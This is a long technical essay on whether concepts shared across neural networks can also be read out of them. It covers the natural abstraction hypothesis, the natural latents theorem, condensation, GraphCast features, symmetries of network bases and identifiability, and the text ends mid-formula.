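# Shared Abstractions and Readable Abstractions in Neural Networks

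## Sharing a concept and reading it out of a network

Nobody who trains a neural network knows in advance which concepts it will form from its data. Researchers ask whether different learners (two networks, or a network and a person) form the same concepts. Separately, they ask whether a person can find those concepts inside a particular network. Writers on AI safety sometimes treat evidence that learners share concepts as evidence that people will be able to read them, and some of the hope of checking AI systems by inspecting their internals depends on that inference.

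An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps what matters for some range of predictions and drops the rest. For example, the temperature of the air in a room summarizes the motions of an enormous number of molecules, and for most purposes nothing else about those motions matters. A concept is an abstraction held in a mind or a network. The convergence claim is that different learners come to represent the same abstraction. The readout claim is that someone can locate an abstraction in a given network's weights or activations and read its value with acceptable effort.

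### Inside a weather network

Weather forecasting is a convenient example because its concepts are familiar and can be checked against outside records. Networks now match or beat strong conventional forecasts with a fraction of the computation, as *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) notes, but understanding of how they work internally has not kept up.

GraphCast, a network from DeepMind, takes two successive snapshots of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours later. Training on 40 years of weather records set its 36.7 million weights, which stay the same for every forecast. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each forecast. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and has 512 activations at each point in each of its 16 processing layers, or about 21 million per layer.

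Suppose a forecast of rain over Paris depends on the air temperature there. The nearest mesh point could carry the temperature in one activation that rises and falls with it. Or it could spread the temperature over all 512 activations, so that a reader can recover it only by multiplying each activation by the right number and adding the results. A variable's encoding is the way activations carry its value. Researchers call a variable a feature if they think the network represents it, and they often picture it as a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations. The single activations, or neurons, provide one set of directions for describing that space (a basis), but features need not line up with them.

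A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe. Sea ice may be a latent for GraphCast, because it affects the atmosphere but, unlike temperature, is not in the model's input. It is not in the output either. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, searched one of GraphCast's middle layers with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two of the resulting features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic ice through the year. They infer that GraphCast derives the extent of the ice from the rest of the weather, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Much else varies with the seasons, and when they repeated the search on a GraphCast with random weights, its features also had daily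 and seasonal rhythms, so the ice latent is so far only plausible.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Why should a forecasting network and a meteorologist end up with the same concepts at all? The best-known argument in AI safety is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has three parts:

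- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds the information that is relevant far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: learners built in very different ways come to learn and use roughly the same summaries.

The argument is that noise hides most of a system's details from anything far away. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting what the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle of rotation, because the jostling of particular atoms has no predictable effect elsewhere. *Natural Abstractions*, a long critical review of Wentworth's work published in March 2023, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse tracks the cat's position and direction because these affect it in ways it can predict,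 while the effects of individual hairs moving are lost in noise. Almost any other creature in its place would track the same things, whatever its goals. Wentworth is interested in this because of alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the quantum states that compose them, so anyone who wants a machine to respect human values has to translate between its concepts and ours.

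All three parts concern which information a learner picks up, not where or in what format the learner stores it. Wentworth also kept these matters apart. He listed efficiently checking whether a system has learned a particular abstraction as further algorithmic work, and he treated a system that represents its abstractions "in a legible way" as the project's holy grail. In a May 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, while modularity is about the internal structure of a system. He wanted two separate concepts so that it would be a non-trivial claim that a system's internal structure comes to mirror the abstractions outside it.

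### Five conditions

The phrase "the network has the concept" covers several things that can hold or fail separately:

1. The network's state determines the concept's value.
2. The network uses that value in producing its output.
3. The value has a stable encoding, the same from one input to the next.
4. A reader with limited data and computing power can find the encoding.
5. The reader can tell which concept it is.

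The convergence claim covers both determination and use, since Wentworth claims that learners learn the shared summaries and use them. The natural latents theorem, the main formal result in this area, establishes at most determination. The readout claim also requires that the encoding be stable, that searching for it be feasible, and that we can recognize what the search finds.

Philosophers and neuroscientists had already made several of these distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things that people may require of an internal state before they call it a representation: that it carries information about the world, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it comes in a usable format, and that the system in fact uses it. Stricter definitions require both information and use. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of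 Human Concepts* (2023) says that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which traces the information and use criteria to Harding (2023), argues that a list of criteria need not include misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The five conditions do not depend on resolving this disagreement, as long as "value" means the value that the network has arrived at, which may not match the actual weather.

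Networks can share readable information that has little effect on their output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports such a case in language models. A probe, which is a simple model trained on labelled examples to predict something from activations, detected information about correctness with 66 percent accuracy, and this information transferred from one model to another. Yet interventions on the whole set of directions that carried it flipped only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of predictions. The signal is modest, and the models may hold the same information in other directions as well.

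Biologists have long faced the opposite case, where they know that a representation is used but not how it is encoded. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the frog's capture of prey. Researchers still debate what exactly the tectum represents and in what format.

Whether a format is usable depends on who or what is using it. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it, and the brain needs further stages of processing to make it explicit. Baker and colleagues give the comparison of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to apply it. Stable encodings and findable ones need separate entries in the list because a cipher can be the same for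 every message and still be unreadable without the key. A failed search is also weak evidence that information is absent, since the information may be in a form that the decoder cannot read.

Searches also require a lot of data. MacMillan and Ouellette used 2.39 billion activation vectors for each layer of GraphCast, a network that is small compared with current language models. They found a feature that partly meets all five conditions. One of the 4,096 directions in their dictionary became active around tropical cyclones, and they could recognise it because another group had already organised volunteers to mark storms on years of weather maps. As a detector, the feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron, on a scale where 1 means finding every marked point with no false alarms.

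They then turned the feature up or down during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The predicted storm strengthened or weakened to match and kept roughly to its path, except at the highest setting, where it grew in a way no real storm could. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature. But a score of 0.48 leaves a good deal unexplained. Either the direction captures only part of what GraphCast computes about cyclones, or the rest of the concept lies elsewhere.

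Even after a successful search, a reader can fail to recognize what a direction represents. *Beyond Linear Superposition* warns that the standard sparse autoencoder, when applied to weather networks, may return directions that combine several physical mechanisms, which a reader could mislabel as a single mechanism.

### Four combinations

Since sharing and readability are separate properties, a concept in a network can have both, either or neither. Unshared concepts are easy to find. MacMillan and Ouellette found "grid-locked" features in GraphCast that activate along the pattern of the network's own mesh and are often unrelated to the underlying weather. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of Wentworth's hypothesis, describes two hypothetical systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white one. Only the system with the colour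 camera forms a concept of blue.

| Shared? | Readable? | A plain case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tropical cyclones: meteorologists have the concept, and MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature in GraphCast that follows it |
| Yes | No | Two weather networks both rely on temperature, but one of them holds it in what amounts to a cipher, and nobody has the key |
| No | Yes | The grid-locked features, which belong to GraphCast's mesh and which anyone can see on a map |
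| No | No | "Blue" in the system with the colour camera, when its twin lacks the concept and nobody has found where the first system keeps it |

Concepts in the second row are a problem for anyone who hopes convergence will make networks readable. The third row matters for people who work with interpretability tools, because a feature that is easy to read may be peculiar to one network. The review *Natural Abstractions* cites an early experiment on convergent learning in which several features of one network had no counterpart in others.

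### How the two claims run together

In a forum thread on the hypothesis, one commenter took it to predict that AI systems will by default become more interpretable as they become more capable. The commenter argued that the hypothesis offers some guarantee about how systems form their abstractions, and that people have a chance of understanding even alien abstractions because they are low-dimensional summaries. But a low-dimensional summary can still be scrambled across thousands of activations, and the commenter assumed nothing about encoding that would rule this out. *Natural Abstractions* presents a more guarded version of the argument in laying out Wentworth's case. If most learners share abstractions, the argument goes, AI systems would at least have simple internal representations of many human concepts, which should make interpretability much more likely to succeed. This inference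 depends mostly on the representations being simple, which does not follow from learners sharing a concept.

The commenter was partly right, because the hypothesis does help with recognition. If learners could just as well track any weighted mixture of a gear's speed and its temperature, a reader who found a variable close to temperature could never be sure that it was temperature. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth claimed that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, so that no natural abstraction has another arbitrarily close to it. If so, a rough match is enough to identify the concept. Another commenter there doubted that each phenomenon has a single natural abstraction, and so considered checking a machine's concept against the human one an important task in its own right. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the further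 worry that two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description. Convergence between machines would then hold but human-compatibility would fail, and the reader could locate the variable without being able to name it.

None of this is about the format in which a network stores a concept. An early comment on Wentworth's "pragmascope", a proposed instrument for measuring abstractions, illustrated the difficulty with a network trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Training makes the network absorb the patterns that recur throughout the data, so different networks trained on those pictures should absorb much the same patterns. To get the patterns back out, one can feed in pictures and look at the labels, or have a generative network produce new pictures. Both methods bring out everything the network has learned, but in a form that gives no overview.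 The commenter concluded that the hypothesis guarantees that the information is in the network somehow, but not that it is in a convenient format or that there is a convenient way to extract it.

Someone replying in the thread accepted most of this but objected that earlier mathematical arguments did suggest a relatively convenient format, although nobody yet knew how to match the variables in those arguments to the parts of a network. The arguments concerned the form that a probability distribution takes once one knows the right summary, and the hope was that it would be one of the simple, well-understood forms in the exponential family. By March 2023, the arguments no longer supported the objection, because Wentworth had told the reviewers behind *Natural Abstractions* that his intended proof was wrong and that he put the chance of the whole statement being false at 80 percent. Even a valid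 proof would not have shown how to match the variables to network parts. So the commenter's point about format stands, and the case for readable encodings has to come from evidence about how networks store what they learn.

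## What the natural latents theorem guarantees

The formal case for convergence now rests mainly on a theorem about two agents who make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: two models can agree about everything observable yet have completely different internal variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that her concept is a function of the other agent's concepts, whatever those turn out to be. They give an exact answer, with error bounds for cases where the assumptions hold only approximately. But the theorem concerns only information, which limits how much it can help anyone who wants to read a neural network.

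### Mediation and redundancy

Call the agents Alice and Bob, and let X1 and X2 be two observations, such as the detailed states of the air at the two ends of a room. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2. They may explain those probabilities with different latents, but each agent's latent has to account for everything that the two observations have in common. This condition is mediation. A latent M is a mediator if

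P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M)

so that anyone who knows M learns nothing further about X2 from seeing X1. If X1 and X2 are two sets of rolls of the same die, the die's unknown bias is a mediator, since the bias is the only reason that one set of rolls is any guide to the other.

Redundancy is the condition that each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. A latent R is redundant if there are functions f1 and f2 such that

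R = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium in a room. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the room, and once we know that reading, the motions of the molecules at one end don't help us predict the motions at the other.

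### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant, then R is a function of M. In the exact case, the proof starts by fixing M at some value. X1 and X2 are then independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if R has a single value. Each value of M therefore determines the value of R. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a flow in which X1 and X2 can share information only through M, so anything that can be learned from each of them separately must have passed through M.

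Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. It is therefore redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The converse also holds. X1 is a mediator between X1 and X2, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. X2 is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob could use either observation as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the definition of redundancy. Therefore, if Alice and Bob agree on the observations and both latents are mediators, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if her latent is natural.

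If Bob's latent happens to be natural as well, the argument runs in both directions and each latent determines the other.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when X1 and X2 obey some deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), and are independent given that shared value. In real cases, natural latents are usually approximate.

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue in *Natural Abstractions* that a change of description can destroy redundancy. They imagine two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point, so the position of either particle reveals the side. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the two numbers no longer share any information. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly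 favours some ways of dividing the world over others. Chan, Lang and Jenner remained tentatively sceptical, because physicists find centre-of-mass descriptions perfectly reasonable.

### Two thousand coin flips

For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(R | M) is the average number of bits that someone who knows M still needs in order to pin down R, and it is zero when R is a function of M. The redundancy error is the corresponding figure for someone who knows only X1, or only X2. The mediation error is the amount of information that X1 and X2 still share once we know M. The theorem then becomes

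H(R | M) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same for another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches and the mediation error is zero. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same median as the first.

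The exception is a coin that is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell compute that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives a similar number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and the chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half is about 0.06. In that range the median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, so there is nearly one bit of uncertainty, and elsewhere there is almost none. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

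The bound is somewhat loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and tracking them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation, treating the number of heads as normally distributed, gives about 0.04 bits. Since the median carries one bit in total, any of these figures means that the bias almost completely determines the median.

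The median in this example is redundant but is not a natural latent, since someone who knows only that heads won can still learn about the second batch by looking at the first. The example therefore shows how a mediator determines a redundant variable, but does not extend to the full result about translation. The error is an average, so a bound of 0.12 bits on a yes-or-no question allows near-certainty in most cases and complete ignorance in about one in eight. Carol's uncertainty is similarly concentrated among the coins that are nearly fair.

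### From Bob to a neural network

The theorem is about variables in probabilistic models, but it applies fairly directly to an idealized network. Suppose that a network receives X1 and predicts the probabilities of X2 perfectly, and take any layer through which all the information from X1 has to pass. The network computes that layer from X1 and computes its prediction from that layer alone. Given the layer's activations, X1 therefore provides no further information about X2, so the layer is a mediator. By the theorem, every such layer determines every natural latent over X1 and X2. Real networks predict imperfectly, so the conclusion holds at best approximately for them. For example, if temperature is a natural latent over the air at the two ends of the room, every such layer in a good predictor must retain information about the temperature.

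The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee to someone reading the network. It guarantees that some function from the layer's activations to the temperature exists, but sets no limit on how complicated the function is, how long it takes to compute, or how many examples a reader would need to learn it.

The theorem also applies to the input layer, which holds only X1. Bob's latent can be X1 itself, and the proof of the converse depends on his being free to choose it. If Bob has memorized the position and speed of every molecule at one end of the room, he satisfies the theorem because the temperature is a function of what he has memorized, even if he has never formed or used a separate concept of temperature. The same is true of GraphCast, the weather network, before it computes anything, because the two snapshots it receives determine everything it will later compute about a storm. The theorem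 guarantees only one of the five conditions for having a concept, which is that the network's state determines the concept's value.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains it. A system that predicts one part of the world from another, and must pass the relevant information through a narrow channel, should therefore tend to represent natural latents. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must reason reliably when any single input may fail should tend to track it. These arguments would support use as well as determination, and would rule out the Bob who memorizes molecules. Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitive expectations and prove neither. Even if both are right, they don't establish how a system stores the latent.

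If Bob keeps only a natural latent, his latent and Alice's determine each other, but they may label the same values differently. For example, if Alice measures temperature in Celsius and Bob uses Fahrenheit, both have natural latents. The same is true if Bob randomly shuffles the degrees of the Celsius scale.

### A shuffled byte

Suppose the temperature takes one of 256 values. Alice stores it as a number from 0 to 255. Bob stores it under a random permutation of those numbers, so he might write 17 as 203 and 18 as 4. Each latent is a function of the other, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. By the theorem's measure, Bob's encoding is as good for Alice as an exact copy of her own.

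But she needs the permutation to read Bob's latent. There are 256! permutations of 256 values, so specifying one takes log2(256!), or about 1,684 bits, more than 200 times the size of the value itself. If someone tells her the true temperature for ten different codes, she gains about 80 of those bits. Those ten cases only rule out ten answers for the remaining codes, so her best guess for a new code has a 1 in 246 chance of being right. She needs 255 different labelled codes to complete the table. If all temperatures are equally common and the cases arrive at random, she will need about 1,300 cases on average.

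Bob could instead multiply the value by an odd number, add a constant and keep the remainder after dividing by 256. This is also a permutation, and his codes may look just as jumbled. But there are only 32,768 such rules, so specifying one takes 15 bits, and a reader who knows that Bob uses such a rule can work it out from two labelled cases, as long as the two temperatures differ by an odd number. The conditional entropy, which the theorem bounds, is zero here too, so it is the same whether a reader can learn the encoding from two examples or has to learn it entry by entry.

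Redundancy helps Alice with the labels, because she can compute the temperature from X1 by herself and so label any case she can observe. With a single byte, she can eventually label every value this way. With a 32-bit value, the table would take about 131 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, and most of its entries would be for values that never appear in her sample. She could not read Bob in unfamiliar situations, when she has the most reason to.

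Wentworth and Lorell's intended application avoids much of this difficulty because the agents cooperate. Agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to denote them. Bob can then look up his own code and say the word for it, and Alice never needs to know how he stores anything. Wentworth and Lorell call the result "translatability in principle", and add that the agents still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. Someone inspecting a network's activations has only the codes, and nobody translates them into words for her.

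### The criticism that the results leave out encoding

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in March 2023, two and a half years before the theorem appeared in its present form. In *Natural Abstractions* they observe that all the results in Wentworth's programme up to that point were about quantities of information, and that information theory does not describe how a system represents information. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function from cryptography that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob applies such a function to X and stores the result, the result has the greatest possible mutual information with X, but recovering X from it would take too long.

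A one-way permutation is hard to read for a different reason than the shuffled byte. The byte's random permutation is hard to read because its description is long, but a reader with the full table could decode it immediately. A one-way permutation can have a very short description, and a reader who knows exactly which function Bob applied might still be unable to undo it, so even a short, fully known encoding may not be readable.

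Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that information theory alone can express what the hypothesis means. When people say that two minds have learned the same abstraction, they mean that the two versions are recognizably the same and fairly easy to translate between. The common belief that shared abstractions would make alignment much easier depends on this reading. The three contrast the information-theoretic approach with interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of universality, which concerns shared circuits inside networks as well as shared information. They allow that the existing results might mostly survive in a theory that accounts for computational limits, and mention that versions of information theory for limited reasoners already exist. But they think that significant additional work and important changes may well be necessary.

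Wentworth replied that he totally agreed, and that encoding was the main thing he had worked on over the previous month and would probably remain so in the near future. He also conceded another of their criticisms, that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite limits while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. The 2025 theorem answers this second criticism well, since its error bounds apply to any two observations, as with Carol's batches. It doesn't address encoding, because every quantity in it is an entropy or a closely related measure, and relabelling a variable's values leaves all of these unchanged.

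### Condensation

The most developed later theory is Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025), which resembles a theory of encoding. *Elementary condensation* summarizes its claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. Condensation sorts information so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it, whereas ordinary data compression mixes all the information together (Demski 2026, *Condensation and relevance*).

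A help desk might keep a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. A good set of notebooks keeps the total amount of text fetched small, whichever questions come in. With only one volume, the clerk has to fetch everything even for a small question, but giving every question its own volume means fetching the same material twice when answers overlap. The best arrangement puts shared material in its own notebooks.

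In the mathematical version, the questions are observations and the notebooks are latents, each of which contributes to a particular set of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes how to score such a model. The score for a group of observations is the sum, over all the latents that contribute to them, of the entropy each latent still has once the latents above it are known. This sum is never less than the entropy of the observations, and a condensation is perfect when the two are equal for every group.

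The example has 36 points in a plane that fall into four clusters, arranged in two pairs. A model that generates all the points from one large latent, as many image generators do, scores well only for the whole set of points, because even a question about a single point requires the entire latent. A model with separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each pair and the common shape of the clusters does much better on most groups of points. It is not perfect, because a single point does not quite determine the centre of its cluster. In a perfect condensation, any single observation determines every latent that contributes to it, which is the redundancy condition again.

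Under Eisenstat's agreement theorem, as Gillen and Chiang report it, two perfect condensations of the same observations must correspond. A concept in either condensation, meaning a latent together with all the latents above it, is a function of the matching concept in the other. For imperfect condensations, a more general result, which *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* calls the objectivity theorem, bounds how much uncertainty remains. It compares a concept in one model with a slightly larger collection of latents in the other, to allow for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, since a natural latent amounts to a condensation with one shared notebook and one more for each observation.

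Condensation advances our understanding of how agents divide up what they know. A natural latent is one undivided variable, so if two parts of the world share both a temperature and a pressure, the natural latents theorem treats the pair as one object. Condensation can separate shared variables when they bear on different sets of observations, and two agents with good condensations will separate them in nearly the same way. Someone who knew a network was organized this way would at least know which variables to look for.

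The theory does not constrain how the agents encode each variable's value. The scores consist of entropies, so Bob can shuffle the 256 values of any latent without changing any score, and he and Alice will still count as having the same concept. "Is a function of" has the same meaning in Eisenstat's theorem as in Wentworth and Lorell's. The latents also do not have to correspond to any particular activations.

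Versions of condensation that count length of text instead of entropy give Bob some reason to avoid encodings with long descriptions. If his notebooks have to contain everything the clerk needs to decode them, a random shuffle adds a table of 1,684 bits, while a cipher with a short key adds only the key and a short program. The theory also assumes that clerks follow instructions perfectly and doesn't count their labour, so it treats a notebook that takes a century to decode the same as a plain one of equal length. It therefore gives Bob no reason to avoid encodings that are merely slow to decode, such as the one-way permutation.

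### Trained networks are not random permutations

A trained network probably wouldn't store temperature as a byte whose values have been randomly shuffled. Each layer of a typical network multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. If one layer stored the temperature in shuffled form, later layers would have to devote weights to something like a lookup table before they could use it. Networks also tend to give similar activations to similar inputs, so 17 degrees and 18 degrees should get neighbouring codes. A random permutation is a worst case, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce one.

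I think this reply is largely correct about networks, but it is an added empirical premise. It doesn't follow from mediation, redundancy or a good condensation score, so anyone who relies on it is no longer relying on the convergence theorems. The premise also has to be fairly specific to be useful, because "not random" covers most of the wide range between an encoding that two examples reveal and one that takes 1,300.

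Theorists who derive a convenient encoding rely on additional assumptions of this kind. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that language models come to represent concepts linearly, as directions in activation space. Their argument depends on next-word prediction, on the kind of solution that gradient descent (the standard training method) tends to favour, and on a simple model of how concepts generate text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a related theorem under two conditions. The possible outputs must be varied enough to expose every combination of concepts, and the input text must leave almost no doubt about the underlying concepts. A model's activations are then a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. This encoding is far more orderly than a shuffled byte, but a reader still has to find the weights that undo the mixture.

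## Changes of basis that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose a network represents temperature as a weighted sum of its activations. The weights that recover the temperature depend on the basis used for the activations. The network's behaviour leaves much of that basis undetermined, because two networks can have different activations and still give the same output for every input.

An example with two activations shows how a change of basis can leave a network's output unchanged. Suppose an input produces the activations (3, 1), and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 2) and adds the results. The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating both pairs of numbers by 90 degrees changes the activations to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the output is still 2 + 3 = 5. Doubling the original first activation and halving its weight gives the activations (6, 1) and the weights (0.5,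 2), and the output is again 3 + 2 = 5.

The stretch does change angles. Suppose a second input produces (1, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 1). Its output is −5 in all three versions. The rotation keeps the right angle, but after the stretch the two activation vectors are (6, 1) and (2, −3), about 66 degrees apart. Anyone who took the right angle as a sign that the network treats the two inputs as unrelated would have to give up that conclusion for the stretched network, even though it behaves identically.

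### Symmetries of trained networks

Real networks apply further operations between one set of weights and the next, and these determine which changes of basis leave behaviour unchanged. The simplest such change is a permutation of the units. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing connections alters the weights but not the function. A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. Reordering does little harm to a reader, since each unit still responds to the same inputs and only its number changes. But there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to match unit 17 in another.

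Rescaling a hidden unit can leave a network's behaviour unchanged if the unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling all of the unit's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. The same works for any positive factor, but not for a negative one, which would turn the unit on for inputs that used to turn it off. Smooth units such as tanh don't have this symmetry, because doubling their input does not double their output. A ReLU unit whose activations are ten times as large as its neighbour's is therefore not necessarily ten times as important.

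Rotations matter most for language models. Nearly all of these are transformers, which keep a vector of activations for each word or word fragment (token) and pass it through a series of blocks. Each block reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back, so all the blocks share one running sum, the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that anyone can rotate this stream without changing the model's output. The construction starts with an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning any rotation or reflection, and changes the weights in four places:

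1. Multiply the embeddings, the vectors with which the stream begins, by Q.
2. Multiply each block's input weights by the inverse of Q, so that the block receives what it received before.
3. Multiply each block's output weights and output biases by Q, so that it adds its result in the rotated coordinates.
4. Multiply the final weights, which turn the stream into predictions, by the inverse of Q.

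Between blocks, the model also normalizes the stream. In the simplest version, called RMSNorm, it divides each vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating before this step gives the same result as rotating after it. Stretching one coordinate, however, changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Doubling the first coordinate increases the length of (3, 1) from 3.2 to 6.1, but the length of (1, −3) only from 3.2 to 3.6. The division would then shrink the first vector much more than the second, and no fixed change to later weights could correct for both.

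The proof requires the same rotation throughout, because every block adds to the same stream. If RMSNorm has learned scale factors for individual coordinates, we first have to fold them into the neighbouring weights. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this treats the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the weights of the preceding block, which leaves a model with RMSNorm that computes the same function. Choosing a rotation for a stream with 4,096 dimensions means choosing more than 8 million numbers, none of which affects behaviour.

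Engineers already rely on this freedom. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its least important directions line up with coordinates, then delete those coordinates. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, and kept 99 percent of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers, the unusually large activations that make it hard to run a model with 4-bit numbers. Rotating would not help if the trained coordinates were like any others, so training seems to make particular coordinates of the stream unusual, even though the function does not require it.

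Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, allow even more freedom. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product is a score that determines how much the first token attends to the second. In the example above, (1, 2) could be the query and (3, 1) the key, with a score of 5. The stretch is allowed here. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that any invertible matrix can act on the queries as long as the transpose of its inverse acts on the keys. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 16,384 numbers free. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This normally reduces the free numbers to 128, a rotation and a scale for each pair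 of coordinates. Scaling the pairs differently can still change the angles between vectors.

The choice of basis can affect working software. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Yao and colleagues observe that two sets of weights for the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. They dispute that the angles explain why KeyDiff works well in practice, but not that it does. They also derive a replacement for the angles that does not depend on the basis, the average squared change in attention scores when one key replaces another.

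### Whether the data determine the latents

The data might determine what the function leaves open. Statisticians have studied this as identifiability, which means whether the data and stated assumptions determine a model's latents up to some class of harmless changes. An early setting was independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from observations that mix them, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. When the mixing is linear and the sources don't follow a bell curve, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale.

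If the mixing can be any smooth function, independence does not determine the sources. Georges Darmois gave the basic construction in the early 1950s. Suppose we observe temperature and humidity, which tend to vary together. We can keep the temperature and replace each day's humidity with its percentile among days of the same temperature. At every temperature, this percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. It is therefore independent of the temperature, and the two variables are a valid pair of sources. We could also keep the humidity and replace each day's temperature with its percentile among days of the same humidity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that the construction can start from any function of the two observations, so almost anything could count as an independent component. According to *Foundations of Independent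 Component Analysis* (2026), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that such solutions exist for any observations with a positive density, along with infinitely many others.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied a similar argument to neural networks. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or position. They proved that if the factors are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on every original factor. For example, if temperature and humidity were independent and followed the same bell curve centred on zero, their sum and difference, each divided by the square root of 2, would also be independent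 and follow that curve. Observations alone therefore give a learning method no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven sets of images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They add that this doesn't make the task hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But choosing among equivalent descriptions requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The natural latents theorem doesn't supply these assumptions, since reversibly scrambling temperature with pressure would give a pair that satisfies the theorem just as well as the original pair does.

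Networks that predict labels or the next word are in a better position, at least at their last layer. Roeder and colleagues consider models in which the probability of an output y for an input x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

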